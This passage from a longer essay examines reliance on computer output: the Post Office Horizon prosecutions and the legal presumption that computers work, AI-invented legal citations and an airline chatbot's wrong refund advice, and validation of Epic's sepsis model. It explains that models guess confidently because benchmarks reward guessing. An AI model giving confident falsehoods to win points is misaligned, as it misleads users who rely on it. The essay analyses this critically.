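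In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, recommended repealing section 69 without replacing it. Parliament did so in a 1999 act, and the repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was reaching the branches. Since then courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) summarises this as "the computer is always right", unless someone can show otherwise. If the defence shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working.

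The Law Commission had respectable reasons. By 1997 computers were everywhere and most of them worked. Requiring proof in every case that the computer had worked would have taken time and money and given defendants a technicality to exploit. A shop or bank might have had to vouch for a machine that another company ran. Section 69 also did little to catch errors in the data, a common cause of wrong output.

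Section 69 had not been much of a barrier to computer evidence either. In 1993 the House of Lords, then the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that the shop's tills had been working, although she had no technical knowledge of them. A Fujitsu employee would have had little trouble saying the same about Horizon. Section 69 would therefore probably not have saved the subpostmasters, at least if courts had kept applying it so leniently.

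The case for the presumption relied on a view from the legal literature that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by wrong data. By 1997 the Pentium was a well-known counterexample, having returned plausible wrong answers to correct inputs only three years earlier. The duplicated pouches were the same kind of error and looked like ordinary deliveries.

The presumption also goes wrong, however obvious or hidden the errors are, because prosecutors don't pick cases at random. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 12,000 branches, and that in one year 60 show a large shortfall because somebody stole and 30 because of a software error. The software has served 11,970 branches correctly, or 99.75 per cent. Yet of the 90 subpostmasters who come under suspicion, a third are innocent. The system's good overall record is therefore very little evidence of a defendant's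 guilt, because juries see only the cases in which something has already gone wrong.

Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that a defendant can rebut the presumption only with evidence that is unlikely to be available without access to the computer system. A subpostmaster needed some sign of a fault before the prosecution had to prove that Horizon worked, but the signs were in Fujitsu's files. A judge could refuse a request for those files as a fishing expedition because the defendant couldn't say what was in them.

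Overcoming the presumption that Horizon worked took a civil action that no single defendant accused of stealing a few thousand pounds could have mounted. The High Court (2019) heard two computing experts and examined Horizon's faults one at a time. Fraser found that the original version had not been remotely robust, and that its 2010 replacement was only somewhat better in its first years. The Post Office settled in December 2019 for £57.75 million, of which roughly £46 million went to the claimants' legal and funding costs.

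### Counting the convictions

Accounts of the scandal give either more than 700 convictions or more than 900, depending on whose prosecutions they count. The lower figure counts cases that the Post Office brought. Any private body in England and Wales can prosecute, so the Post Office acted as the supposed victim, the investigator and the prosecutor. The higher figure adds cases brought by other authorities, including the Crown Prosecution Service, the public prosecutors in Scotland and Northern Ireland, and the benefits department. The benefits department prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). Neither figure includes the thousands of people who paid up and never went to court.

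In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions before it. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon or to disclose what it knew, and that these prosecutions had been an abuse of the court's process. It upheld the other three because Horizon's figures had not been essential to them. Hearing the remaining cases on appeal would have taken many years, and some victims were too old, or too wary of courts, to appeal. So in May 2024 Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland without individual appeals. It covered convictions for offences such as theft, fraud and false accounting in connection with post office work, dating from when the branch was using Horizon. Scotland passed its own act.

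It was extraordinary for a legislature to overrule the courts' verdicts without looking at the individual cases. The act probably cleared a few people who had stolen. Ministers accepted that, and their choice seems right, because the alternative was to leave hundreds of innocent people convicted while the courts sorted through evidence that nobody could trust. The act left out convictions that the Court of Appeal had already upheld, and those from the benefits department's prosecutions.

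The retired judge Sir Wyn Williams has chaired a public inquiry since 2020. The first volume of his report, published in July 2025, covered the scandal's human impact and redress. He found that the scandal may have led at least 13 people to kill themselves. Senior people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could make errors, yet the organisation maintained the fiction that the system's data was always accurate.

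By 30 September 2026 the schemes had paid more than £1.7 billion to 14,000 people and settled 87 per cent of claims, according to Lloyd. The average payment was about £120,000, but recipients ranged from people who lost a few thousand pounds to people who went to prison. Those with convictions have until 31 July 2027 to apply. LBC's *Ministers must clear Horizon shortfall claims by end of the year* reported in June 2026 that Fujitsu had not said how much it would contribute, or when.

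### Reform by rulebook

In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still fit for purpose. It proposed to cover only evidence that software generates, such as the output of an accounting program, and to exclude evidence that a device merely captures or records, such as text messages and photographs. The exclusion is sensible, since an engineer shouldn't have to vouch for every photograph. But the government classed breathalyser readings as captured evidence, although a breathalyser calculates its reading from a measurement of the person's breath.

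PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project based at Northumbria University, responded by proposing three tiers of scrutiny for complex probabilistic systems, semi-automated technologies, and regulated devices that follow fixed rules. Courts would examine a system more closely the more complex and opaque it was and the less a regulator supervised it. The burden of proof would move to the prosecution. A breathalyser could pass fairly quickly because someone outside the case has tested that type of device, while a program that estimates the likelihood that two faces match would need much more scrutiny.

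Tiers are better than a single rule for everything, but Horizon shows how a court could misapply them. Horizon's rules were fixed and its arithmetic was simple, so a busy judge might have accepted it with little scrutiny as the sort of thing computers do well. It was dangerous because it was enormous, because its faults were recorded where users couldn't see them, and because no regulator had approved it for use as evidence. For the tiers to work, courts have to give those features more weight than how sophisticated the software is.

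In February 2026, during debate on the Victims and Courts Bill, the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69, so that prosecutors would have to offer a "reasonable demonstration" that their hardware and software were reliable (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). The law reform charity JUSTICE supported her proposal in its briefing *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026) and argued that the growth of AI and deepfakes made the change more urgent.

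She returned on 10 March with a milder version. It would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought that nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. This answers the worry about cost fairly well, since most computer evidence would go unchallenged and need no expert. Lord Arbuthnot, who had campaigned for the subpostmasters for years, said the minister had told him that France, Germany and India all have stricter requirements for computer evidence than England does, and he observed that their criminal courts still function.

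The minister, Baroness Levitt, preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, and Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment. Arbuthnot was willing to give the minister the benefit of the doubt, but noted that her plan would not remove the presumption itself. He also asked what would happen in civil cases, which the criminal rules don't cover. In the same debate (Parallel Parliament), Lord Beamish complained that the consultation had been treated as "too hard to deal with", and Baroness Kidron asked how people would make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence against them. UK Parliament (2026) published the Victims and Courts Act in May, and it left the presumption in place. Any protection for defendants now depends on the new rules and on guidance to prosecutors.

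The rules most need to answer Kidron's question, partly because so few Horizon cases were decided on contested evidence. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office offered to drop a charge of theft. A test that the court applies at trial doesn't help a defendant who has already pleaded guilty. It would help more if the prosecution had to hand over the list of known errors, and the record of who could alter the data, before the defendant decides how to plead. That needn't cost much, because a competent supplier already keeps both.

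Meanwhile the Post Office has been defending an older system, Capture, which some branches used between 1992 and 2000. Unlike Horizon, it ran from floppy disks on separate computers. A 2024 report by the advisory firm Kroll found that it was probably faulty as well, and the government has agreed to compensate Capture's victims. Beamish told the Lords that the Post Office was nonetheless opposing the first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

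### The subpostmaster, the Post Office and the courts

Many subpostmasters did not believe Horizon, so it is odd to ask whether they were reasonable to rely on it. They relied on it only in that they acted as if it were right, by paying money they were sure they didn't owe. A subpostmaster who had put her savings into a branch couldn't switch to another accounting system, and her contract gave her no other way to trade. She could keep paper records as well, and a few people did, but that meant repeating by hand the work Horizon was supposed to do. Even then, if her records disagreed with Horizon, she had only those records to set against the computer's.

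Signing false accounts is harder to excuse, since it meant stating that the safe held cash that was not there. But a subpostmaster who signed was usually trying to keep the branch open until somebody found the mistake. A reasonable person in her position would have complained loudly and in writing, though Castleton was ruined by complaining.

The Post Office had good reason to use Horizon as its accounting system. Accounting was among the most mature uses of computers, and Robert Worden, the expert the Post Office called in the civil case, thought Horizon no more complex than the systems of the large banks he had worked for. An organisation with thousands of branches needs an accounting system, and errors need not do much harm if it corrects them when they come up. Using the same figures to send people to prison requires far more certainty. It also requires a check, which only the Post Office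 could have insisted on, by asking Fujitsu about Horizon's known faults before charging anyone.

The Post Office's prosecutions had certainly become unreasonable by the autumn of 2010, though the exact date is hard to name because knowledge of Horizon's faults was scattered across two organisations and many departments. That autumn, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu met to discuss a bug that had caused errors in the accounts of about 60 branches. Their meeting note included a warning that news of the bug could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. A few weeks later a jury convicted Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had asked repeatedly for more of Horizon's records. The Post Office had evidence that the defence needed and did not hand it over, which was wrong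 under any theory of when to rely on computers.

The courts are a more difficult case. A judge in 2003, with a statement from Fujitsu that the system was sound and no evidence against it, applied the law as it stood. But the presumption covered only whether the computer was working, not whether the money had existed or the defendant had taken it, and in many cases nobody could show where the money had gone. Judges and juries treated the shortfall as proof of theft. They also saw one defendant at a time, so a court in Guildford had no reason to know that someone in Bridlington had told the same story. The Post Office did know, because it was the opposing party in both cases.

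## False answers from AI in court filings and customer service

A lawyer who doubts a case cited by a chatbot can look it up in minutes, whereas a subpostmaster who doubted Horizon's figure had nowhere to look up the right one. Yet courts have recorded more than 2,000 instances of people relying on false material from AI, mostly invented citations. Customers who ask a company's chatbot about refunds fall between these two cases, because they could often find the policy elsewhere but have little reason to think they need to.

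### Why language models produce false statements

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers trace such false answers to both stages of a model's training.

In the first stage, the developer trains the model on a huge body of text until its output resembles that text. Kalai and colleagues show that even a model trained only on true sentences would generally produce some false ones. To avoid falsehoods, a model must in effect separate true statements from plausible false ones, and sometimes the text offers no way to do that. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns, but if the text never mentions a woman's birthday, there is no pattern that favours the right date over the other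 364.

They express this as an inequality. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. Call a statement "true" if the model gives it a probability above a certain cutoff, and "false" otherwise. Then, roughly:

error rate of the model's own statements ≥ 2 × share of the test sorted wrongly

The factor of two comes from the half-and-half mix. The exact version subtracts two corrections. The first is the ratio of true statements to false ones, which is tiny for birthdays. The second measures how poorly the model's probabilities are calibrated, which Kalai and colleagues argue is small after the first stage. So if 10 per cent of the birthday statements fall on the wrong side of the cutoff, at least about 20 per cent of the birthdays the model produces will be wrong.

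A simpler estimate uses the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays do, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. The number of facts that appear once indicates how many never appeared, just as a birdwatcher who has seen many species only once can assume she has missed many others. Citations of minor court decisions are probably similar to birthdays, because few documents mention any one decision and nobody could work out the volume and page number from a rule.

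The estimate comes from earlier work by Kalai and Santosh Vempala. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this work counts a statement as a fact only if it belongs to the body of documents that the training text came from. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that isn't in Wikipedia, even if the statement is true. The 2025 paper mostly avoids this oddity by defining errors as plausible falsehoods.

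In the second stage, developers adjust the model to make it more useful and accurate, and they judge progress largely by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing scores slightly better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score this way. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit for "I don't know", but an answer containing a falsehood may still score higher.

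"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes that benchmarks state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The instructions would set a confidence level *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, while a right answer would earn one point and "I don't know" would earn zero. With *t* at 90 per cent, the penalty is nine points. A model with a 95 per cent chance of being right would gain half a point on average by answering (0.95 − 0.05 × 9). With an 80 per cent chance, it would lose one point on average (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), so it would score better by admitting that it doesn't know.

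This explains well why models guess, but it is also convenient for OpenAI, where Kalai and two of his three co-authors work. Developers decide how to train their models, and they could reward honest uncertainty today and accept a lower place in the rankings. A model that always answered "I don't know" would be useless, so developers have to decide how many wrong answers to accept in exchange for more right ones.

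### Research tools built for lawyers

Companies that sell legal research tools try to reduce false answers with retrieval-augmented generation. The software first searches a library of real cases and statutes, then gives the passages it finds to a language model, which writes an answer from them. Studies show that this helps. But Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

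*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2024) was the first systematic test of these tools. Its title echoes LexisNexis's advertising, which had promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. The researchers, based mainly at Stanford, wrote more than 200 legal questions and registered them in advance so that they couldn't change them to suit the results. They put the questions to Lexis+ AI (from LexisNexis), Ask Practical Law AI and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (both from Thomson Reuters), and the general-purpose model GPT-4, then reviewed the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained incorrect information or falsely claimed that a source supported a point.

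The specialised tools hallucinated 17 to 33 per cent of the time, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), which cites the 2025 journal version. Westlaw's tool hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two and was accurate 42 per cent of the time.

A vendor could keep a promise of real citations and still sell a tool with these error rates. Suppose the tool links to a real case but reports that the tenant won when the landlord did. The citation meets the vendor's narrow promise, but the tool is still badly flawed, and lawyers are less likely to notice this kind of error because a quick search will find the case.

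These figures describe products from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then, so the share of wrong answers may no longer be a sixth. UNC Law Library was still citing the figures in June 2026, probably partly because outsiders struggle to test these products. Magesh and colleagues note that the products' conditions of use are far more restrictive than those of AI systems in other fields. A law firm that subscribes today may have little evidence of their accuracy beyond an old error rate and the vendor's assurances.

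### Invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material that AI made up. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill reported that it had 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States. The list grew by about five entries a day between those dates.

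The list can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without a mistake. It also leaves out false citations that no judge noticed. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes the list as crowd-sourced, so better reporting may account for some of the growth.

The best-known entry is Mata v. Avianca, which a federal judge in New York decided in June 2023. Two lawyers with limited access to a legal database used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. After the judge and the opposing side challenged the citations, the lawyers filed what they presented as copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. They had relied on ChatGPT to confirm its own answers. The judge, Kevin Castel, fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.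 According to Charlotin's summary of the ruling, Castel punished them for failing as gatekeepers and for standing by the false cases instead of promptly admitting the problem.

Buying professional tools doesn't remove the need to check. In Lacey v. State Farm, an insurance dispute in a federal court in California, a lawyer wrote an outline in 2025 using Google's Gemini and two tools made for lawyers, CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision. Colleagues at a second firm put material from the outline into a brief, and nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. The retired judge handling the dispute said the cited cases had persuaded, or at least intrigued, him until he tried to find them. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000.

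The invented cases may have come from Gemini, so Lacey is weak evidence against the professional tools and better evidence about how people use them. The second firm received an outline from a fellow lawyer and had no particular reason to wonder which program had produced each line. As an example of a specialised tool hallucinating, UNC Law Library cites a 2026 appeals court decision, United States v. Farris.

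Courts make lawyers responsible for checking their filings for reasons that have little to do with AI. In American federal courts, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry into the law behind it, whether a trainee or a chatbot did the research. Judges and opponents act on what she has signed. If she cites a case that doesn't exist, the opposing lawyer spends hours searching for it at a client's expense. Judge Linda Kevins of New York made this point in a January 2026 ruling, adding that invented opinions may harm the reputation of the judges they name. One southern state has changed its court rules to spell out the duty, requiring filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

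For these lawyers, then, unchecked use was misuse.

### A passenger and an airline's chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow applications after travel. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

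Air Canada's best argument was that Moffatt could have found the mistake by clicking a link in the chatbot's answer, which led to a page with the correct policy. Christopher Rivers, who decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for the Civil Resolution Tribunal, replied that the airline had not explained why a customer should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest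 and fees.

The ruling is sensible, but people often overstate its importance. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. Air Canada also relied on the terms of its contract without giving the tribunal a copy, so a better-prepared company might do better. The chatbot may not have been a language model, since Air Canada never described how it worked and Moffatt used it a few weeks before ChatGPT was released. The reasoning applies either way, because Rivers held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

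### What separates the lawyer from the passenger

Checking these answers often takes little expertise. A person needs no legal training to find out that a case doesn't exist, and Moffatt could read a refund policy. Legal training matters more when the case is real but the chatbot has misdescribed it, since a layperson who looks up the case may not understand what it decided.

The lawyer and Moffatt also both had a source to check against, but the lawyer's was much better. The court's own record settles whether it issued a decision. Moffatt could only have found a second statement from the same airline that contradicted the first, and would then have needed a third source to determine which was right.

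The lawyers faced a fine because of their professional duties, but people without lawyers also have some duties to the court. In 2023, a court in Maine dismissed the complaint of a self-represented litigant who had cited invented cases, and ordered the litigant to pay legal fees. In Western Australia, another litigant who had cited fictitious cases lost his appeal but received no penalty.

The most important difference is who offered the tool. Air Canada put the chatbot on its website to tell customers about its own rules, and it could have made the chatbot's answer true by paying the refund. Neither OpenAI nor anyone else could make the cases in Mata real. A lawyer misled by Air Canada's chatbot would have had the same claim against the airline as Moffatt.

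### When a check is worth its cost

A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that a result is wrong, *s* the share of errors the check would catch, *L* the loss from an error that gets through, and *c* the cost of checking. Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the user pays *c* and still loses *L* in the cases that the check misses, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*L*. Checking is cheaper when

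*c* < *p* × *s* × *L*

Suppose a tool invents one citation in 50, a search of a legal database catches 95 per cent of invented cases, and an invented case in a filing costs the lawyer $5,000, the amount of the fine in Mata. Checking a citation then saves her $95 on average (0.02 × 0.95 × $5,000), so the search is well worth doing if it takes about $10 of her time.

| Chance that the citation is false | Value of the check | Worth $10? |
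|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | $95 | Yes |
| 1 in 475 | $10 | Break-even |
| 1 in 10,000 | Under 50 cents | No |

She usually doesn't know *p*, but she only needs some reason to think it is above or below one in 475. To show from a clean record that it is below, she would need about 1,425 citations (3 × 475), each checked and found correct, by the rule of thumb from the Pentium case. At $10 each, she would spend $14,250 before she could stop checking, and she would have to start again if the vendor changed the model.

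A lawyer who is unsure how often a tool invents citations should use the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. If the tool invents either one citation in 50 or one in 10,000, a 10 per cent chance of the higher rate is enough to make a check worth about $10. Not knowing the rate is therefore usually a reason to check a new tool. Early checks also help her estimate how many false citations to expect later, as when she finds two in the first hundred.

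The value of *s* depends on what kind of mistakes the tool makes. If it mostly misdescribes real cases, searching for a case's name might catch only one error in ten, and the check in the first row of the table would then be worth $10 instead of $95. To catch more errors, she has to read the case. Suppose that takes half an hour, costs $100 and catches 80 per cent of errors. With *p* at one in 50, reading is worth only $80, so under the formula it seems she should cite cases without reading them.

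No court would accept that. The figure for *L* is wrong because it includes only the fine, which is what she loses herself. Her client may also lose the case, the opposing side pays for the wasted search, and the judge may repeat the error in a ruling that other people then rely on. If those losses add just $2,000, reading the case is worth $112. People who bear only part of the loss will check too little, which is one reason for courts to impose the duty as a flat rule rather than let each lawyer calculate whether to check. The figure for *s* is also right only if she stays alert, and people often miss errors when they review a machine's work.

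The same calculation is less favorable to Moffatt. Clicking the link and reading a page might take a dollar's worth of time. If that caught nine errors in ten, with $650.88 at stake, checking would have been worthwhile for anyone who thought the chatbot was wrong more than about once in 590 answers. Many people would now expect it to be wrong more often than that. The tribunal's decision still seems right, because the airline could prevent the error much more cheaply. If 10,000 passengers ask about bereavement fares, checking the answer takes $10,000 worth of their time, whereas one employee could correct it in an afternoon.

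### Who should bear the loss

Judges have long used a calculation like this to decide whether someone was careless. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that failing to take a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. The law professor Andrew Selbst argued in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that AI makes this kind of standard hard to apply to the people who use it. Negligence depends on what a reasonable person could foresee, and the user of an opaque system may know that it sometimes makes mistakes but be unable to predict when. People who supervise a fast system may also lack the attention or reaction time to step in. If the user was not careless, the victim has no negligence claim against them.

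Invented citations are a simple case by this standard, because the problem is well known and citations are easy to check independently. The case of the traveller with the mistranslated medicine label is much closer to what worries Selbst, because the traveller had no such check.

One argument for leaving the loss with users is that they chose to rely on the tool. A lawyer who saves ten hours of research with a chatbot keeps the benefit, so it seems fair that she also bears the risk. This is persuasive for a lawyer who runs her own practice, but less so for a junior lawyer, whose firm may have told him to use the tool and cut his research time. It doesn't apply to someone like a subpostmaster, who had to use the system or give up the business.

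The argument for making developers pay is that they know more about how often their models fail and are the only ones who can retrain them. But if developers paid for every error, a lawyer would have less reason to spend $10 on a search to check a case, and developers might withdraw their tools from the uses where errors cost the most. If users always paid, developers would have less reason to reduce errors their customers can't see. It seems better to divide the loss according to who could have prevented it. A lawyer should pay for the loss caused by an invented case she could have looked up. The vendor should pay at least part of the loss if it advertised accuracy that its tests didn't support.

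Contracts often determine who is responsible for an AI's mistakes. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that a major provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for them. The law firm contrasts this with the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. The bill could make both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them liable when an agent hacks something. An agent carries out a task in several steps using other software, so it can act on a false answer before anyone reads it. The bill would not help someone whose chatbot only gave a wrong answer.

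Managers don't agree on who is responsible either. The Wharton School's *2026 AI Adoption Report* (Knowledge at Wharton, 2026), led by Jeremy Korst, Stefano Puntoni and Prasanna Tambe, draws on a survey of 1,416 leaders and employees at American companies (Business Wire, *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth*, 2026). According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, about a quarter of respondents would blame a serious error on the employee who used the AI, another quarter on that employee's manager, and a similar share on the company's risk team. Only about 10 per cent named the vendor, and roughly as many were unsure.

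The split was different in a survey by the tax software company Avalara, where 22 per cent named the vendor as responsible and 23 per cent said that responsibility was unclear or lay with no one, according to Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI*. The difference in the vendor figures may come largely from the wording, because Avalara's option applied only where a contract made the vendor responsible.

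Neither result shows who ought to pay, and asking generally about "AI errors" mixes up cases that call for different answers. Entrepreneur describes a retailer whose AI sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 customers in under six hours because an employee had made a mistake in its instructions. The employee was at fault, and the company made the error worse by letting the messages go out unread. If the instructions had been sound and the model had invented the refunds, the employee would have been using a flawed tool correctly, and blaming them would make little sense. Many companies have not yet drawn this distinction. Korst said that when he asked senior leaders who was responsible, they most often answered that they had never thought about it, according to Báo Hà Tĩnh's *AI gây sự cố, ai phải chịu trách nhiệm?*, a Vietnamese news report that cites Bloomberg.

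## Two medical AI systems: sepsis alerts and breast screening

In sepsis, the body's extreme reaction to an infection damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in American hospitals have it. Doctors need to start treatment with antibiotics and fluids early, but at first they often can't tell who has sepsis. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, says people can be certain only after the fact. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert can examine the patient, but she can't look up whether the alert is right. Radiologists who see nothing on a breast scan may wait up to two years to learn that they missed a cancer.

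Hundreds of hospitals adopted an AI model for sepsis alerts that apparently nobody independent had tested. A Swedish breast screening programme tested its AI on more than 50,000 women and compared them with as many others screened without it.

### How the sepsis score reached the wards

Epic Systems makes the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses data from each patient's record to score their risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The first version was a logistic regression, a formula that gives each item in the record a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches it. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, according to *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before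 Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024).

The model was easy to adopt because it came with software the hospitals already had. Epic had also paid health systems up to $1 million in incentives for adopting its predictive algorithms, according to a STAT investigation summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. By 2021 the sepsis model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic had built it from about 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The customers' evidence that it worked was Epic's internal documents and some results that Epic had reported together with customers.

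### One true alert in eight

An external validation tests a model on patients from places that did not supply its developers' data. In 2021 Andrew Wong, Singh and other Michigan researchers published what they called the first independent validation of the sepsis model. They reviewed 38,455 past hospital stays by 27,697 adults at their medical centre, which was not one of Epic's three data sources. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7 per cent.

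At the threshold Michigan used, a score of six, the model had a sensitivity of 33 per cent, which means that it flagged a third of the patients who developed sepsis. Its specificity was 83 per cent, so it left 83 per cent of the other patients unflagged. It flagged 18 per cent of all patients. These figures, which Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* sets out, are enough to work out how many alerts were true. For 1,000 hospital stays, they give:

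| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sepsis** | 22 | 44 | 66 |
| **No sepsis** | 159 | 775 | 934 |
| **Total** | 181 | 819 | 1,000 |

Of the 181 flagged patients, 22 had sepsis, which is 12 per cent or about one in eight. In general, if *P* is the share of patients who get the disease,

share of alerts that are true = (*P* × sensitivity) ÷ (*P* × sensitivity + (1 − *P*) × (1 − specificity))

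The share of alerts that are true depends heavily on *P*. In a hospital where only 1 per cent of patients developed sepsis, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would be right in about one alert in 50. A supplier therefore can't promise a hospital a particular share of true alerts without knowing how common sepsis is there.

The researchers also measured how well the sepsis model ranked patients. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, it ranked the pair correctly 63 times in 100, where guessing would average 50. Wu and Zhang's face classifier scored about 95 on the same measure. Epic's documents and the joint reports had put the sepsis model's score between 76 and 83. MedCity News (2021) mistook the 63 for the percentage of patients classified correctly, which was about 80 per cent at Michigan's threshold. Software that never gave an alert would have classified more patients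 correctly, about 93 per cent.

Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but Epic had asked a different question. It had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals assign inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. A model built this way learns to predict that doctors will recognise sepsis, which is much less useful to them than predicting the sepsis itself.

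Kamran and colleagues tested how much this mattered, using 77,582 stays at the same centre. When they counted every score up to the patient's discharge, the model ranked a random pair correctly 87 times in 100. This fell to 62 when they counted only scores from before the patient met the definition of sepsis. When they also left out scores from after staff had started to test or treat for sepsis, it fell to 47, slightly worse than chance. The model's first version used antibiotics as an input, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor had already prescribed them.

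### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration without the tuning a hospital should do first. It said their low threshold suited a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients, and that ward doctors and nurses should have a higher one. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a statement in which Epic also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

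The threshold argument is weak. Michigan's hospital committee had chosen a threshold of six for its real alerts, which was within Epic's recommended range. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and would then have missed more. The 63 would have been the same at any threshold, because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

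A better argument is the 183 patients whom the model flagged and who had not received antibiotics in time. Over the ten and a half months of the study, the model flagged about 22 patients a day, and about four a week were in this group. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour's delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality. Checking each flagged patient for five minutes would take a nurse less than two hours a day and might get four people a week treated sooner, which many hospitals would consider a good use of her time.

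But this assumes that one look per patient is enough, that the nurse recognises sepsis when she sees it, and that she keeps looking carefully when only one flagged patient in 38 is someone her colleagues would have treated late. The Therac-25's operators pressed P dozens of times a day, which suggests that people don't keep this up. The study used old records, so it couldn't show whether anyone would have acted on the alerts.

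### The second version

In 2022 Epic replaced the model with a version that hospitals can train on their own patients. It uses many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and organ damage, which it said didn't exist when it developed the original model (Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*). By August 2025 Epic counted 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

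In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report the largest test so far, covering 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, each of which had trained the model on its own patients. To compare the systems fairly, they set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Random pairs ranked correctly | Threshold needed | Alerts that were true |
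|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 82 in 100 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science | 6.4% | 85 in 100 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Georgia | 3.5% | 90 in 100 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Ohio | 1.8% | 92 in 100 | 35 | 20% |

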